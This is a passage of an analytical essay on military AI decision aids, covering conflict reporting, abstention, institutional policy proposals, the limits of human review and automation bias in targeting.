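When two good sources contradict each other, software can show both instead of combining them into one intermediate number. Fusion programs based on Dempster's rule already calculate the degree of conflict, so showing it requires little more than adding it to the display. Language models are less dependable at reporting conflicts. In *WikiContradict* (2024), Yufang Hou and colleagues tested them on 253 sets of contradictory Wikipedia passages. Given both passages, the models struggled to give answers that reflected the disagreement, especially when noticing it required some reasoning.

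If 5 per cent of 1,000 targets are flagged for conflicting reports and an analyst needs an hour to investigate each flag, the flags add 50 hours of work. A lower threshold for flagging would catch more errors but might produce so many flags that staff clear them without reading them. The students in Skitka's engine study weighed two conflicting sources sensibly, but they had no queue and no time limit.

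Software can also withhold an answer when its evidence is weak. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) tested an image classifier that rejected images when its confidence fell below a threshold. On a large public collection, the method guaranteed with 99.9 per cent probability that no more than 2 per cent of the classifier's answers would be wrong, counting an answer as right if the true label was among its top five. The classifier had to leave about 40 per cent of the images unanswered to meet that limit. The guarantee holds only for images like those used to set the threshold, so decoys could defeat it.

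Language models gained less. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues also tested a method that declined to answer some questions, based partly on whether the documents contained enough information. Among the questions it did answer, the share answered correctly rose by 2 to 10 per cent.

When software declines to label an object, someone still has to decide what it is. If 400 of 1,000 objects are left unlabelled and each takes an analyst five minutes, the staff needs another 33 hours, and these are likely to be the hardest cases. The meaning of "unknown" also depends on the rules. Aboard the Vincennes, it came with "assumed enemy", so the crew's inability to identify a contact became a reason to suspect it.

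### What institutions are asking for

Policy researchers and international bodies want rules about how armed forces buy and use decision aids. The table lists the main requests from five sources. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) addresses military commanders. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, address the Pentagon, and the ICRC addresses states and developers. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, is mainly about design. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of voluntary commitments that the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have joined.

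| Source | Main requests |
|---|---|
| CSET | Commanders decide when and where units may use an aid. Operators in lethal operations pass exams, units recertify regularly, and an officer in the unit records incidents. |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | The Pentagon extends its directive on autonomous weapons to decision aids. A named person is accountable for each engagement, operators review every AI-generated target at each stage, and lawyers review the aids themselves. |
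| ICRC | People make all legal judgements. Users can challenge an output, compare it with another source and take time to deliberate. |
| Pfaff | Designers make uncertainty visible and assess people, data and software as one system. |
| Political Declaration | States define each system's uses, test it throughout its life, train users to avoid automation bias and keep records that others can audit. |

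CSET and Pfaff disagree about how much a good track record proves. CSET wants units to share performance figures so that experts can confirm that an aid still works. Pfaff agrees that such records are useful for a label like "tank", which a person can compare with the sensor data. But he argues that they help little in judging a plan or an assessment of enemy intentions, because a failed plan may still have been the best available and a successful one may have worked by coincidence.

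Pfaff therefore proposes measuring whether a system makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps people form plausible explanations and improves through feedback. In his example, software notices armoured vehicles in an odd formation. Soldiers suspect either a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable, such as air defences, and then search for signals consistent with either explanation. This approach carries a risk, because collecting signals that are equally likely under both explanations would make the staff feel better informed without helping them choose between the two.

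The ICRC wants to preserve time for deliberation, and points out that slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. Pfaff wants forces to adapt faster than their enemy, which he considers more important than deciding faster. These aims are compatible when a force can choose when to start an operation, but not when it has only a minute to respond to an incoming missile.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want suppliers to provide logs and human-readable records of a model's reasoning. Such records could help an inquiry, as the data tapes from the Vincennes did, if they show how the model actually reached its answer. But the experiments on explanations are a reason to be cautious about showing the records to operators during a decision.

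Indirect evidence supports some of the other requests. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. That supports naming the person who does the checking as accountable, but gives less support for naming a distant commander who sees only the approved list. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong prompts people followed, but not the number of events they missed.

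Compulsory vetting would address errors such as the outdated entry for the Minab school. If each check took an hour, 20 people working 12-hour days would need just over four days to check 1,000 targets. The same team could check a random sample of 100 in five hours, but if ten of the 1,000 targets were wrong, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the sample included none of them. Starting with the oldest records and the sites closest to homes and schools would probably be better.

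Linking databases might have brought the analyst's 2019 note to the planners' attention. It could also create new errors, because two databases containing copies of the same old entry would appear to confirm each other once connected. The links therefore need to carry each record's origin and date as well as its content.

Incident reporting can reveal patterns that no single user sees. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how the US road safety regulator examined nearly 1,000 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance software. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added alerts and controls through a software update, but no training. In April 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into the update. Without records of later crashes, it would have had little basis for judging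 whether the changes worked.

Error reports are useless if managers blame the user every time. Britain's Post Office prosecuted 736 branch managers for theft and fraud because of a faulty accounting system, when hundreds of similar cases should have raised doubts about the software. In war, reporting is also limited to the errors that staff discover. Restricting a system's use has a similar weakness, since a commander can forbid its use in snow if testers have found a problem there, but wouldn't know to forbid it in conditions whose effects nobody has measured.

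### What a human reviewer can check

Governments and companies often answer concerns about decision aids by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This is a strong safeguard if the person has evidence of their own. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A reviewer who looks at the video and sees no weapon can stop the mistake without knowing why the software was wrong.

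Suppose the reviewer has only the fused picture, with a red symbol labelled "launcher, 67 per cent". She can check whether the symbol is inside the permitted area, whether its location is on a no-strike list and whether the proposed weapon is suitable. She might also notice an obvious error, such as a launcher in the middle of a lake. But she can't tell whether two of the reports came from the same witness, when a sensor last detected the vehicle or what the next most likely label was, so she has nothing to check a wrong but plausible symbol against.

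In that case her approval adds almost no evidence. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and she rejects one in ten on instinct, she removes on average 10 wrong recommendations and 90 right ones, and 10 per cent of the remaining 900 are still wrong. She could do better by rejecting those with the lowest confidence scores, but the software could do that without her. If instead the original video lets her catch half of the wrong recommendations while rejecting 5 per cent of the right ones, 5.5 per cent of those she approves are wrong.

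According to the ICRC, software can combine many steps that people once handled separately, so that the user can only choose whether to trust the whole result. The ICRC considers a single aid's output unlikely to be enough to judge whether a target is lawful. It proposes checking the output against another source, which addresses this problem only if the second source is independent of the first.

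Reviewers can make an aid's results worse even when they have the original evidence. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* summarises five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. A simulated aid that was more than 90.5 per cent accurate improved their performance, but they consistently did worse than the aid would have done alone, because they overturned some of its right answers and failed to correct some of its wrong ones. For example, if an aid makes five errors in 100 cases, a reviewer who corrects two of them but overturns three right answers leaves six.

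Wood and Rebera place more hope in good judgement, which they think armed forces can train but never fully reduce to rules. They argue that people notice morally important details that no designer thought to include, such as a reason to spare a lawful target. That is a good reason to keep a person in charge even if software becomes better at identifying vehicles. But good judgement still requires information. Wood and Rebera also acknowledge that putting a person in the decision process does not guarantee that the person can intervene, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that human review cannot prevent every accident.

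### Errors without an aid

The strongest reply to these criticisms is that people also make serious mistakes without decision aids. Estimates cited by Bryant and Smith put the rate of friendly fire in the two world wars at 10 to 15 per cent. In their first checkpoint experiment, 24 people did the task without help, with a rifle-mounted device that queried a figure's transponder, and with the map of friendly positions. Compared with no help, both aids significantly increased the share of enemies they shot and reduced the share of friends they shot.

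People tended to hold fire without an aid but to shoot with the map, perhaps because they took the lack of a blue dot as a sign of an enemy. Every figure in the simulation was a friend or an enemy, but in a town most people without a blue dot would be civilians, and the same habit could get them killed.

Checks that delay a decision can also get people killed. A launcher may fire while a reviewer looks for a second source, and a crew facing an incoming missile may die during a compulsory pause. Delay usually does little harm when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. The ICRC itself accepts that decision aids can help commanders, who have a legal duty to assess information from all available sources.

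An armed force could test the reply by giving the same cases to people alone, the aid alone and people using the aid, then counting wrongful strikes and missed threats for each. It would also need to record how many targets each group approved in a day to compare total errors as well as error rates.
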